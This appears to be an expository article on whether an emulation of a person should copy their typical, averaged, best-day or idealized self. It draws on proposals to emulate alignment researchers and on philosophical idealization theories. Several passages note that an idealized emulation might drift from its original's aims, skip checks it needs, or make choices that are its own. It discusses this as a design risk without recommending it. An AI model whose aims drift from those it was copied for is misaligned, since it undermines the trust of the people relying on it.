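# Which version of a person an emulation should copy: the typical, best-day or idealized self

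## The versions of a person an emulation could copy

An emulation of a person is a system built to produce the answers, judgments or work that one particular person, the original, would produce. The term comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that reproduces the inner workings of another machine. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) applies the term to brains. It reserves "emulation" for a one-to-one model with all the relevant properties of the original system, and calls a model with only some of those properties a simulation. A digital rerun of a scanned brain, which no one can make today, would be an emulation of a person. A language model trained on someone's letters and essays is also an emulation in a looser sense, as long as its purpose is to answer as that person would.

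Sandberg and Bostrom call the question of which properties are relevant to an emulation a crucial issue. They mostly have physical detail in mind, such as whether a model needs only neurons or molecules too. The same question comes up about behaviour, because people vary from day to day. They sleep badly, lose interest and get interrupted, and they might change their minds if they had longer to think. So the builder has to decide which version of the person the system should copy.

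The typical self is the person as they are across ordinary days, including tired and distracted days in their usual proportion. The averaged self keeps the person's stable tendencies and drops the day-to-day variation. Builders often use it as a stand-in for the typical self, though the person may never have had a day that matches it. The best-day self is the person at the highest level they can repeatedly reach when rested, motivated and undisturbed. The idealized self is the person as they would be after some stated improvement, such as full information, more time or the removal of reasoning errors. The steps from the actual person to the idealized one are called the idealization procedure, and philosophers disagree about what they should be.

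### Copies of an alignment researcher

The choice matters most when the copies have real work to do, such as research on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Alignment researchers are few and the work is slow, so several of them have proposed copying themselves. In *What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers*, johnswentworth gives the basic argument that the copies would do no worse than the researchers would have done and could run faster than real time. *Project MIRI as a Service*, named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment group, proposes a cheap version: collect everything a researcher has written, train the best available language model further on those texts, and repeat this whenever a better model comes out. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* instead proposes training a system from scratch to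 imitate what a person does in many circumstances, with recordings of the person's brain activity as an aid. It describes a scenario in which this makes alignment research perhaps 100 times faster.

Each of these proposals leans towards one version of the researcher, although none is explicitly about that choice. johnswentworth wants the simulated researchers to live in a "stable, research-friendly environment" for a long time. Few actual researchers live in one, so this proposal leans towards the best-day self over the typical self. Training on published writing leans in a less obvious direction, since a finished essay is what its author was willing to sign after several drafts, perhaps over several months. A commenter on johnswentworth's post describes a researcher who wakes repeatedly at the same moment, with a written record of earlier work but no memory of it. Whoever built this would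 have to choose the moment, and if the researcher had a cold then, every copy would have it each time it woke.

Automated alignment research already exists without emulating particular people. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic put nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 to work on an alignment problem, and described the experiment in *Automated Alignment Researchers*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) then used automated researchers to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy, and compared them with 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours on the same benchmarks. Emulating a particular person is supposed to add a known set of aims. johnswentworth argues that a good imitation of a researcher is about as well aligned as the researcher, and *Alignment as uploading with more steps* predicts that people will trust their own emulations more readily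 than a commercial chatbot.

Picking the wrong version would do less harm if someone could check the copies' output. When a problem has a checkable answer, a builder can run a mediocre copy many times and keep the answers that pass. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* separates the parts of alignment research that resemble normal science from the conceptual parts, where people evaluate results mainly by thinking about them, which may not be enough. A tired copy's mistake in a conceptual argument could therefore go unnoticed.

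### Responses and states

To distinguish the versions, let R(x, s) be the original's response to problem x in state s, where the state covers whatever varies from day to day, such as sleep, mood, distraction and workload. Let p(s) be the share of days on which the original is in state s. Responses still vary somewhat by chance when both x and s are fixed, so R(x, s) is a draw from a range of likely responses.

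| Version | What the emulation returns for problem x |
|---|---|
| Typical self | R(x, s), with a state s drawn at its usual frequency p(s) |
| Averaged self | the average of R(x, s) over all states, weighted by p(s) |
| Best-day self | R(x, s*), where s* is a favourable state that the original really reaches |
| Idealized self | R*(x), where R* is the output of the idealization procedure |

Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, similarly treats what a person does at a given moment as a draw from a distribution that depends on internal state and context, and adds a second rule for how experience changes that state. Sandberg and Bostrom also use one rule to update a system's state and another to turn the state into output. On their strict definition, a copy is an emulation only if its rule for updating the state matches the original's, and a simulation if only its output is similar.

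The rule for how states follow one another matters especially for the typical self, because bad days come in runs. A typical-self emulation that drew a new state at random every morning would have the right number of tired days but no exhausted weeks. The frequencies p(s) also come from a life with evenings and weekends. If the builders run a copied researcher without a break, it is unclear which frequencies count as "usual", and a faithful copy might wear out.

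Averaging works for numbers, such as a probability or a rating, but nobody can average two drafts of a proof. For most research, the builder would have to average something that shapes the work, such as the researcher's tendency to prefer one kind of approach, and then generate a single piece from that average.

### A reviewer with three kinds of day

Suppose the researcher's job is to review colleagues' safety arguments for errors. In this invented example, the researcher finds 50% of the errors on tired days, 70% on ordinary days and 90% on fresh days. Tired days make up 30% of the total, ordinary days 50% and fresh days 20%.

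The reviewer's average is 0.3 × 50 + 0.5 × 70 + 0.2 × 90 = 68%. An emulation of the typical self finds 50%, 70% or 90% of the errors, depending on which kind of day it draws, and averages 68% in the long run. An emulation of the averaged self finds 68% every time, although the reviewer doesn't score 68% on any kind of day. An emulation of the best-day self finds 90%. The records contain no figure for the idealized self, because the reviewer has never worked with unlimited time or without reasoning errors.

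The typical and averaged selves have the same mean here, but they can give different results when several copies read the same paper. Suppose two typical-self copies each have their own randomly drawn day. If their misses are independent, both miss a given error with probability 0.32 × 0.32, or about 10%, so together they find about 90%, the same as one best-day copy. If the errors found on a worse day are always among those found on a better day, the second copy helps only when it draws the better day, and the pair finds about 75%. Two copies of an averaged self that always gives the same answer find 68%, the same as one copy.

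The 68% is also an average of scores, and averaging the reviewer's verdicts on each error would produce a different copy. Suppose the copy flags every error that the original would flag on most days. If the errors are nested as in the 75% case, the copy finds 70% of them, missing those the reviewer catches only when fresh. If the reviewer instead had the same 68% chance of catching each error on a random day, the copy would find all of them and outperform the best-day self.

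How much real people resemble this reviewer depends on the task. Grimstad and Jørgensen, in *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, had seven experienced software professionals estimate the hours that sixty programming tasks would take, in three sessions about a month apart. Six of the tasks appeared twice, in different sessions. The higher estimate exceeded the lower by a mean of 71% and a median of 50%, and the correlation between first and second estimates was 0.7. One participant estimated 80 hours for a task and later estimated 30 for the same task. Seven people is a small sample, and nobody recorded how tired they were, so the gap mixes the effect of the day with chance.

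One study measured daily changes in mental sharpness in 184 university students, who for 12 weeks took short daily tests of the speed and accuracy of their thinking and reported on their goals. According to *Day-to-day fluctuations in cognitive precision predict the domain-general intention-behaviour gap*, a rise of one standard deviation in a student's own sharpness was associated with as much extra progress as about 40 minutes of work. The gap between best and worst days was equivalent to about 80 minutes, according to the University of Toronto's *How much difference does being mentally sharp make?* That difference is noticeable but considerably smaller than the invented reviewer's swing from 50% to 90%.

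A person's character varies over time, as their sharpness does. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that only 18 to 33% of the variance in momentary personality, such as how outgoing someone is at a given moment, lies between people. The rest is variation within the same person over time. *How Stable, Really?* reviews work by Fleeson and Gallagher, who found that the typical individual regularly showed most levels of most such states. Bauditz and colleagues also describe a theory that a trait is a distribution of momentary states. If that is right, an averaged self with one fixed level of each trait leaves out part of the personality it is meant to copy.

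In some laboratory results, however, the occasion makes little difference. *Within-subject reliability, occasion specificity, and validity of fluctuations* cites an experiment by Faßbender and colleagues on cognitive control, roughly the ability to hold back a habitual response, in which the occasion explained only 2% of the variance. For tasks like that, R(x, s) hardly depends on s, and the typical, averaged and best-day selves are nearly the same.

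### Better performance and changed aims

In all three of those versions, the responses come from the actual person, who has the same aims throughout but pursues them better in some versions than in others. The tired reviewer wants to find errors just as the fresh one does, and would agree the next morning that the missed errors were errors.

Idealizing a person can change what they aim to do. A reviewer given full information and a century to think might find 99% of errors, but might also conclude that most of these papers ask the wrong question and stop looking for their errors. That reviewer could find fewer errors than the tired one without having become worse at anything. The percentage of errors found would then be the wrong measure, so the problem is not only that the figure is missing.

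This is a serious matter for the alignment proposals, because the argument that copies will do no worse than the researchers assumes that both have the same aims. A researcher's idealized self might abandon the whole line of research or decide to work towards a different outcome for the world. It might be right to do so, but anyone who chose to copy the researcher because of their known aims would no longer have that reason to trust the result.

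The boundary between the best-day self and the idealized self is not always obvious. It depends on whether the original person reaches that state and can reach it again. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* ends with the remark that "a more agentic version of me" would probably have founded a startup already. That version is a best-day self if the author sometimes has weeks that energetic, but an idealized self if it would take a different temperament.

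A person's aims also vary somewhat from day to day. The Toronto students set themselves more challenging goals, especially academic ones, when they were sharp. This looks like a change in what a person attempts more than in what they care about. A researcher takes on a harder problem when fresh and an easier one when tired, but for the same reason. Still, a builder who copies only a researcher's best days will get an emulation that makes more ambitious plans as well as fewer mistakes.

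Changes over years differ from day-to-day variation. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, recalls that a language model trained on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett affirmed that robots can have beliefs, as Dennett had long held. When Dennett answered the same question late in life, he denied that today's smart machines have beliefs. One reader suggested that Dennett had changed his mind by thinking further. If so, the late Dennett is a little like an idealized version of the early one, though the early Dennett would not have given the later answer on any day in the 1980s, good or bad.

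### Records that could test each version

Comparing a copy with a single answer from the original tests very little, because the original might have answered differently the day before. Brunet proposes judging a copy against the person's own variability, and calls it a category error to compare the copy with what the original did six months later. Some tests of present-day language-model copies already partly account for this variability. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes one in which the copies reproduced people's survey answers 86% as consistently as the people did when asked again.

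Scores of this kind favour the averaged self. If someone answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question on 70% of days, a perfect copy of their typical self also says "yes" 70% of the time. It matches the person's answer on a random day in 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), which is also how often the person's own answers on two random days agree. A copy that always says "yes" is less lifelike but matches in 70% of cases.

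To test a copy of the typical self, a builder needs the original's answers to the same or closely matched problems on many unselected days, and has to compare the whole spread of those answers with the copy's. The same record can test a copy of the averaged self if it includes enough repetitions for day-to-day variation to cancel out. For the best-day self, the builder should use several days that count as good on independent grounds, such as sleep and freedom from interruption, because choosing the days with the best results would favor lucky ones. Records of ordinary working days can't test a copy of the idealized self. The nearest substitute is what the original concludes after going through part of the idealization procedure.

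## Philosophical arguments for and against the idealized self

Long before anyone thought of building an idealized self, many philosophers tried to explain what makes something good for a person, or gives a person a reason to act, in terms of what an improved version of that person would want. Someone building an emulation has a different purpose but also needs an idealization procedure that gives a definite result. Most of the objections to the philosophers' accounts are also reasons to doubt that a builder could have such a procedure.

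Accounts of the idealized self start from subjectivism, the view that a person's own desires make things good for that person. But actual desires can be poorly informed. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the examples of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that the two are incompatible, and someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it after a taste. Subjectivists therefore usually look to what the person would want with full information. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who judged which of two experiences was better by the preferences of people acquainted with both, and to Henry Sidgwick.

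### What the improvement adds and removes

Richard Brandt's version of the idealized self, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), changes the person relatively little. The person goes over the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly, a process Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy. Some desires fade as a result, while others survive or appear, but nobody corrects the person's values directly.

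*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes a 1986 passage in which Peter Railton gives an ordinary person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete knowledge of A's own mind, body, history and circumstances. The resulting person, A+, also has no defects of instrumental rationality, which means A+ never fails to take the means to an end. A's good depends on what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual situation.

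Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), also removes incoherence from a person's desires. In a passage quoted in Horne's *Too many cooks* (2022), Smith holds that deliberation changes people's basic desires mainly when they ask whether those desires are "systematically justifiable". Someone who wants to help a neighbour, a colleague and a stranger on a train might come to want to help people generally, and then lose the wish to see a disliked cousin fail. Smith also expects that fully rational people would converge on the same desires. If that were right, it wouldn't matter whose aims a builder of idealized emulations started from.

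Under Brandt's procedure, the reviewer who finds 68% of errors on average might lose a wish to please a senior colleague after vividly picturing what that wish leads to. Railton's procedure would also give the reviewer every fact about the subject of the paper. Under Smith's, the reviewer might notice that leniency towards friends' papers has no justification, and drop it.

### From example to advice

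The simplest view treats the idealized self as an example to follow, so people should do what their idealized selves would do. Muehlhauser and Williamson's *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* describes a problem with this view. Someone who wants to see a film has a good reason to look up when it starts, but their fully informed self wouldn't look it up, because they would already know.

Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. People commit it by defining a fact about someone by what would be true under some condition, when that condition would change the fact. Here the moviegoer's reason comes from ignorance, so full information removes it. As Sušnik explains the objection, a person's reasons may depend entirely on not being ideally placed. For instance, a forgetful person has a reason to write lists, and a short-tempered one to leave the room.

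Railton's wording avoids the simple form of the conditional fallacy by treating the idealized self as an advisor. According to *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, we should look to what A+ (the idealized self) would advise A (the actual self) to do. The informed moviegoer knows that their actual self doesn't know the showtimes, so they would recommend looking them up.

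An emulation built on the example model reads a paper with the idealized reviewer's knowledge and patience and lists the errors. One built on the advice model reports what the idealized reviewer would want the actual reviewer to do with the paper, such as reading the proofs in the morning and leaving the statistics to a colleague. To give that advice, it has to know how the reviewer works when tired and how often the reviewer is tired. It therefore needs a good model of the typical self, which an example-model emulation could in principle do without.

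Builders who want copies to do research themselves will probably prefer the example model, and then the conditional fallacy becomes a practical problem. An idealized researcher who never makes mistakes doesn't need a second reader. Any real emulation will fall short of that ideal, so if it behaves as the ideal researcher would, it will skip checks that it needs.

The advice model has its own problems. Sušnik notes that defenders who revise their view to avoid the fallacy have trouble accounting for how reasons explain what people do. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, adds that the advisor needs some standard for turning its own wishes into advice. Someone may want a neighbour to clean a shared path more often, but this doesn't make cleaning good for the neighbour. Similarly, an advisor who wants leisure for itself and hard work for the actual person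 might just be unkind. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent makes the theory circular, because benevolence means promoting someone's good, which the theory is meant to define.

A builder can avoid the circle by stipulating a standard, such as "advance the aims that the original has now", because the builder isn't defining anything. Part of the advice then comes from the builder, who should say so.

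### Lives that one mind would have to live in turn

To advise on the best life, the idealized self has to compare all the lives open to the person. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable. In Muehlhauser and Williamson's reconstruction, his argument rests on the premises that some lives can only be evaluated by someone who has experienced them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Sobel's example is a first kiss. An advisor who had tried many possible first kisses could no longer experience the next one as someone who had never kissed anyone would.

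Living the lives one after another therefore fails. Sobel considered a version with amnesia, in which the advisor forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life is unlike living it, and the advisor may end up with a perspective too different from the earlier ones to judge them fairly. The advisor might also go mad. A person's outlook also changes with age, so there is an idealized version for every moment of life, and these versions may disagree.

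Full information doesn't always settle even a comparison between two lives. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes someone who knows that they would prefer being single if they married, and would prefer marriage if they stayed single.

Muehlhauser and Williamson asked whether Sobel's objections also threaten coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that acts on what people would want after improvements of this kind. They suggest a parliament in which several versions of the person vote and trade with one another. The versions start from different moments and develop along different paths. This avoids amnesia and gives discordant versions a way to reach a decision. But no member has lived every life, so members may misjudge what they haven't experienced. And if most of the possible lives would drive the person insane, choosing members at random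 could produce what Muehlhauser and Williamson call "a vote by the mad".

Another reply rejects the premise that someone has to live a life to judge it. In the comments on their article, Yudkowsky points out that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, which is not a reason to give him heroin. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, reports a similar reply by Anton Tupa, who doubted that knowing what something is like is itself an evaluation. This seems right about heroin, but it is harder to apply to someone who comes to love opera after a year of listening. That person has gained both knowledge of what opera is like and a new desire for it, and nobody has a method for removing the desire while keeping the knowledge.

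Gwern replies that Sobel demands an evaluator who never errs, which no system of ethics could provide. Builders can accept this reply more easily than philosophers can. Muehlhauser and Williamson similarly distinguish a definition of someone's good, which has to give a plausible answer in every case, from a method for finding out what is good for them, which can be useful when it is only roughly right. But if there is no correct ranking of two very different lives for a person, an emulation can't approximate one. Sobel's argument is therefore strongest against an emulation that chooses its original's career or religion, and has little force against one that checks proofs, because a reviewer can read the same proof twice.

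Sobel also worried that the advisor, used to a far better existence, might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. People sometimes view the prospect of a severe brain injury this way, and they may be judging the size of the loss rather than the quality of the life that remains. Yudkowsky answers that people typically feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as gains, which makes their choices inconsistent, and that an idealization procedure would have to remove this inconsistency anyway. Another commenter says the advisor would recommend raising the actual person to its own level.

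Both replies show how a designer could avoid the problem, but someone would first have to decide that caring more about a loss than an equal gain is an error. A milder form of contempt, such as thinking the original's half-finished projects don't deserve attention, may be harder to prevent by design.

### Whether the improved person speaks for the original

Connie Rosati asked in 1995 why anyone should care what their idealized self wants. As Norlin (1995) summarizes her argument, a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about, and an idealized self acting as an advisor may care about other things. The advisor needs empathy to understand how it feels to hear a friend list one's faults. But a tactless person without empathy may be unmoved by that advisor's wishes, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed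 self wants them to.

Rosati also doubted that the advisor could exist. Some people must choose between becoming attentive to others and becoming insensitive to them, and fully appreciating either life takes a certain kind of personality. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change personality to suit each life, and might be left with no personality on which to base a preference.

Don Loeb made a related complaint in the same year. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, quotes Loeb's remark that the informed counterpart would be so different from the subject that it is hard to see how its motivations, even those for the subject, could be relevant. Loeb also thought that learning enough would take many lifetimes, and that limiting the information to the science of the person's own day would make what is good for them depend implausibly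 on when they lived. Gwern objects that lack of time is a problem for humans but needn't be one for a sufficiently powerful mind. That may be so, but a more powerful mind also differs more from the subject, which strengthens Loeb's complaint about relevance.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, takes this to an extreme with "galaxy Joe", a version of the author whose brain is the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, which compute something the actual Joe has no concept for. The actual Joe can choose this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe sees something precious or his values have gone wrong. The builder of such an emulation couldn't tell either, and asking the original person wouldn't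 help.

Philosophers have answered Rosati in several ways, and not all of the answers help a builder:

- Norlin suggests limiting the information to what the person is capable of knowing, which gives an account that Rosati might accept. Shemmer quotes a passage in which Rosati allows the improved standpoint some authority as long as it addresses the concerns that led us to seek it.
- Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, counts a person's ideals as part of their motivation. The tactless person may want to be kinder, and then an empathetic advisor speaks for something already there.
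- Sarch (2010) rejects Rosati's starting point and argues that something can be good for people who are incapable of caring about it.

Sarch may be right about what is good for people, but someone building an emulation can't use the reply. It is hard to justify calling something an emulation of a person who could never come to care about its conclusions. The replies of Norlin and Beaulieu are more useful because they keep the idealized self close enough to the original that the original could come to care about its conclusions. They also make the idealized self much less than all-knowing, and it may end up resembling the best-day self with more information.

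### Why improve the person at all

David Enoch's paper "Why Idealize?" (2005) raises a more basic objection. It makes sense to check a watch's battery before reading the time, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter, since whatever the watch showed would be correct. Enoch argues that subjectivists, who think that desires make things good, similarly have no reason to improve the desires first, unless they implicitly believe in an independent truth that better desires would track.

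Enoch rejects the defense that idealized desires give more plausible results. He grants for the sake of argument that they do, but considers it ad hoc to adjust a theory until it gives the right answers. He makes an exception for theories openly intended to revise how we talk about value. Sobel points out that Brandt and Railton offered their theories with that aim, so the exception is large.

Sobel's main reply in 2009 is that improving someone's desires gives them an accurate forecast of what their options would be like. A desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, a desire for something that doesn't exist. Careful ice cream tasters clean their palates between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time and vary the order. These steps improve the test even though nobody knows in advance which flavour should win. How each flavour tastes is an independent fact, but the taster's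 preference still determines which is best.

Shemmer disagrees with Sobel even about ice cream. In this example, the advisor has tasted vanilla and prefers it, while the actual person knows only chocolate. For a subjectivist, tasting vanilla caused the advisor's preference but didn't justify it, so the advisor has no reason to offer the actual person. Shemmer thinks it is circular to reply that the actual person wants pleasure and vanilla would provide it, because a desire theory was meant to explain pleasure and well-being. Sobel's view is probably still the more intuitive one when the choice is only about dessert.

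Sobel's reply seems to succeed, but only for part of what people usually include in an idealized self. Accurate information and a vivid imagination improve the forecast. Greater coherence, a stronger will or a century of further thought might not, and this argument gives no reason to add them where they don't. Sobel accepts that this rationale doesn't support an idealization that lacks the promise of a perfect forecast. In 1994 Sobel doubted that anyone could have such a forecast for every life.

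Enoch's watch analogy justifies making an emulated reviewer better at finding errors in proofs, because whether a proof contains an error doesn't depend on the reviewer, just as the time doesn't depend on the watch. The original person then matters only as a starting point, and a better reviewer copied from someone else would do as well. Which papers deserve a review at all may depend on the reviewer's own values. If so, the builder has only Sobel's rationale, which allows corrections to the reviewer's understanding of the papers.

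### Choosing the idealization procedure

Someone who wants an idealized self still has to say which one. Carlsmith compares people with an imaginary robot whose goal of maximizing paperclips is written in a particular place in its program. Engineers could make this robot far more intelligent and then check that the goal was unchanged. People's values aren't written in one place but are jumbled together with their habits and beliefs, and the idealization procedure is meant to turn the jumble into a coherent set of values. A builder can't tell the procedure to keep the person's true values unchanged, because nothing counts as those values until the procedure has finished.

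Carlsmith argues that full information isn't enough to determine the right procedure for idealizing a person. Someone who knew every fact would still have to decide how to weigh a simple principle against a strong intuition, or which voting rules a parliament of selves should use. Many procedures look equally good and may give different results, a problem Carlsmith calls indeterminacy.

We could perhaps define the idealized self by how the person currently wants to reflect, such as calmly or with certain friends. But these wishes may conflict, and it is unclear why they should overrule the person's other wishes. Some people would also choose ways of reflecting that lock in their present ignorance, and we would want to call that a mistake.

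The remaining way to choose an idealization procedure is to ask which one the idealized person would choose, which is circular. Carlsmith compares it to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select. Requiring the idealized person to approve of the procedure that produced them achieves little, because someone brainwashed into maximizing paperclips would also approve of the brainwashing, since it led to more paperclips. It is also hard to find a natural place to stop idealizing. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, one can always ask why there aren't a hundred copies, or why nobody checks their work.

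Carlsmith offers two replies. The first is that different procedures might converge on the same values, though nobody has shown that they do. The second is that we might tolerate some vagueness. Hardly any plausible idealized self wants to spend its life eating bricks, for example, and such agreement can guide us even if the selves disagree about much else. For a builder, this means that idealized emulations might be more reliable for rejecting options than for choosing them.

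A commenter on Carlsmith's essay proposes moving toward the idealized self in baby steps, with each slightly improved version approving the next. The commenter adds that even simple steps involve value judgments, and that the method soon leaves only the hard questions. A practical advantage is that the original can inspect the first few steps. But after a hundred steps, the original has approved only the first version and might be horrified by the last, even though each version approved the next.

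Carlsmith's final worry is that people who treat the idealized self as an authority become passive, always trying to obey someone else. But the theory can't guide someone who already has full information, because under it they should do whatever they would do with full information. That person has to choose, and Carlsmith thinks the choice partly creates their values. When a friend was upset that their idealized self might turn out like the villain Voldemort, Carlsmith replied that the friend could simply reject that self.

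If this is right, emulation has a limit that better data wouldn't remove. A system can reproduce choices a person has made, and perhaps choices they are already disposed to make. But on questions the person hasn't settled, there may be nothing to reproduce, and the choice would be the emulation's own.

### Two orders of reflection

Carlsmith also suspects that a person's final values depend on the order in which they learn things, even if they eventually learn everything. An invented case shows how this can happen without any factual mistake.

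Suppose the reviewer now has to decide whether to publish papers that reveal weaknesses in a safety method. Publishing helps developers repair the weaknesses but could also help attackers exploit them. For one paper, the reviewer knows that withholding it would delay repairs, which counts as 1 unit of harm, and that publishing it carries a 10% chance of a serious attack. The reviewer is unsure how bad an attack would be compared with the delay, and begins by counting it as 10 units. The expected harm of publishing is then 0.1 × 10 = 1, the same as the harm of delay, so the reviewer is undecided.

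In the idealization procedure, the reviewer spends a year with people harmed by an attack and a year with developers who suffered because someone withheld a paper. If the year with victims comes first, it doubles the weight the reviewer gives to attacks, and the reviewer concludes that no gain in speed makes up for irreversible harm. If the year with developers comes first, it halves that weight, and the reviewer concludes that anyone who keeps a result secret must show that publishing it would do more harm than good. The reviewer then judges the other group's troubles by the principle from the first year, and the second year changes the weight by only a fifth.

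| Order | Weight at the start | After one year | After two years | Expected harm of publishing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims, then developers | 10 | 20 | 16 | 1.6 | Withhold |
| Developers, then victims | 10 | 5 | 6 | 0.6 | Publish |

The two idealized reviewers have the same information and experiences, but one withholds the paper and the other publishes it. Each can explain why the other went wrong, and each is glad to have lived the two years in the order they did.

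The order of evidence doesn't matter to an ideal reasoner judging facts, because Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives the same final probability in any order. One might object that order shouldn't matter for values either, and a builder could require each year to have its full effect whenever it comes. The weight would then go from 10 to 20 and back to 10, or from 10 to 5 and back to 10, and the reviewer would be undecided again. If one year had a stronger effect, the reviewer would reach a decision, but it would depend on a rule the builder had added. That rule is open to question, because people often take a standard from one experience and apply it to the next, which we usually call learning.

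The case shows that opposite conclusions are possible, but not how often real people would diverge like this. Experiments with reconsidered choices provide some evidence on that question. The possibility of divergence makes it less informative to test an idealized emulation by taking the original person through part of the procedure. The original can go through it in only one order, so agreement with the emulation would not show what the original would have concluded in the other order.

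### Choosing among several idealized selves

Horne reaches a similar conclusion without relying on order. Horne imagines a woman called Greenie who wants health, good relationships, interesting work and, above all, to protect the environment. With full information, she might equally well become a marine biologist, a climate scientist in New York or a green-technology banker in Brussels. On a subjectivist view, she might also become an eco-terrorist, if she would find that life fulfilling. Both the eco-terrorist and the conservationist are idealized versions of Greenie, yet the eco-terrorist would despise the conservationist and horrify her.

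Horne rejects breaking ties between idealized selves by choosing the one closest to the actual person. This is partly because closeness is hard to measure and partly because all the idealized selves are equally the person, so resembling the actual person gives none of them extra authority. The second reason is weaker for emulations, because someone who copies a researcher for their known aims already has a reason to stay close to those aims. But closeness is still hard to measure, since a builder could compare desires by number, strength or how long the person has had them.

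Horne also considers letting the idealized selves vote. The two reviewers would tie. More reviewers might produce a majority, but Horne doubts that a complicated vote among selves whose reasons contradict one another would move the actual person.

Horne's preferred solution is to let the actual person choose which idealized self to trust, much as a voter chooses a representative and then leaves the decisions to them. This is attractive for a builder, who could try it on a small scale by showing the original several candidate emulations, explaining how each arrived at its views and asking the original to pick one. Horne admits that the solution fails if the person's choice is itself indeterminate. Day-to-day variation could make it so. If the original would choose the cautious emulation when tired and the bolder one when fresh, the builder still has to decide between the typical self and the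 best-day self, this time as the one who makes the choice.

### Smaller improvements

Many of these difficulties come from how much the idealized self is improved, and some philosophers had always asked for less. According to Sobel, Bernard Williams required only that people avoid false beliefs, and David Lewis required only accurate powers of imagination. Fumagalli also defends a modest version, in which a person's welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, meaning those the person can form with accurate information about the options and a reasonable degree of consistency. Fumagalli calls the version with complete information and unlimited abilities extreme and untenable.

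Critics of the modest version say it assumes an inner rational agent, and that psychology has no evidence of one. Fumagalli replies that the assumption is unnecessary. The economists Bernheim and Rangel, for example, count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. When the person's choices vary with the circumstances, Bernheim and Rangel leave the question open unless they can show that some choices rest on a misunderstanding of the options.

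Critics also say there are several ways to make a person's preferences consistent and no neutral way to choose between them. Fumagalli accepts that such judgments depend partly on values, but thinks a range of answers is often good enough. If people will pay different amounts for the same thing depending on how a seller describes it, an economist can still state a minimum and a maximum. Bernheim concedes that this works less well for people who are inconsistent about nearly everything.

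An emulation along these lines would correct only the reviewer's misreadings of a paper and false beliefs about its subject. It wouldn't settle whether to publish the paper about the safety method. At most, it could report that the weight on attacks might reasonably end up anywhere from 6 to 16, and that the decision changes at 10. But a builder could check its corrections, which nobody can do with Railton's A+. If the emulation changes its verdict after learning that it misread a figure, the builder can point out the same misreading to the reviewer and see whether the reviewer's verdict changes too.

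## Proposals for AI systems that fix which version is copied

A working copy of a person has to start in some state, run for some length of time and have something to consult, so its designers can't leave open which improved self counts, as a philosopher can. Economists, AI researchers and ethicists have proposed designs that settle these points, at least roughly. Nobody has built any of these designs in full, so the case for each rests on reasoning and on what we know about people today.

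### Restarting a worker from a rested state

The most detailed design for copying people at their best is in a forecast, Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), which applies standard economics to a world in which brain emulations, or "ems", are cheap. Employers copy the most productive people, mostly at a subjective age of 50 or more, when their productivity peaks. Most of the work falls to "spurs", copies that start when a workday begins and retire or end by its close. A spur has all the memories of the em it came from and deals mostly with other spurs. Many spur tasks take about an hour of subjective time.

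In a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Robin Hanson draws on fatigue research to estimate that mental work lowers performance by about 0.1% per minute and that rest restores about 1% per minute. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, gives the example of an emulated surgeon who sleeps for one night. The hospital saves the surgeon's rested state and starts a copy from it. When the copy gets tired, it finishes its operation and the hospital deletes it. Another copy from the same saved state performs the next operation, so the surgeon never needs to sleep again.

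Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, had already described a more selective version. The operator regularly saves a worker's state, picks the one in which the worker is most productive, and starts a fresh copy from it for each short task. If a job takes longer than the peak lasts, a copy first learns what the job requires. The operator then saves a new state and splits the rest of the job into short tasks. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity several times for tasks under an hour.

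Hanson's spur is a copy of the worker on an ordinary morning, while Shulman's copy is the best-day self. An operator who chooses the best state by its results may choose one that was only lucky. Unlike an employer of humans, the operator can check for this by starting the same saved state a hundred times, each on a different task, and seeing whether it does better than the others.

Most of the savings from spurs, or short-lived copies, may come from not running them outside working hours. Hanson expects spurs to cut costs by a factor of two or three. People work perhaps 8 to 12 hours out of 24, so an employer would save about that much just by not running copies through their evenings and nights. Replacing tired workers with fresh ones adds much less. By Hanson's figures, a worker who starts fresh and works for an hour averages 97% of full performance, then needs six minutes of rest, which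 brings output down to about 88% of what a permanently fresh worker would produce. Replacing the worker every hour raises this to 97%, an improvement of about a tenth. A builder who wants better judgment, and not only more hours of it, should therefore expect less than a two- or threefold gain.

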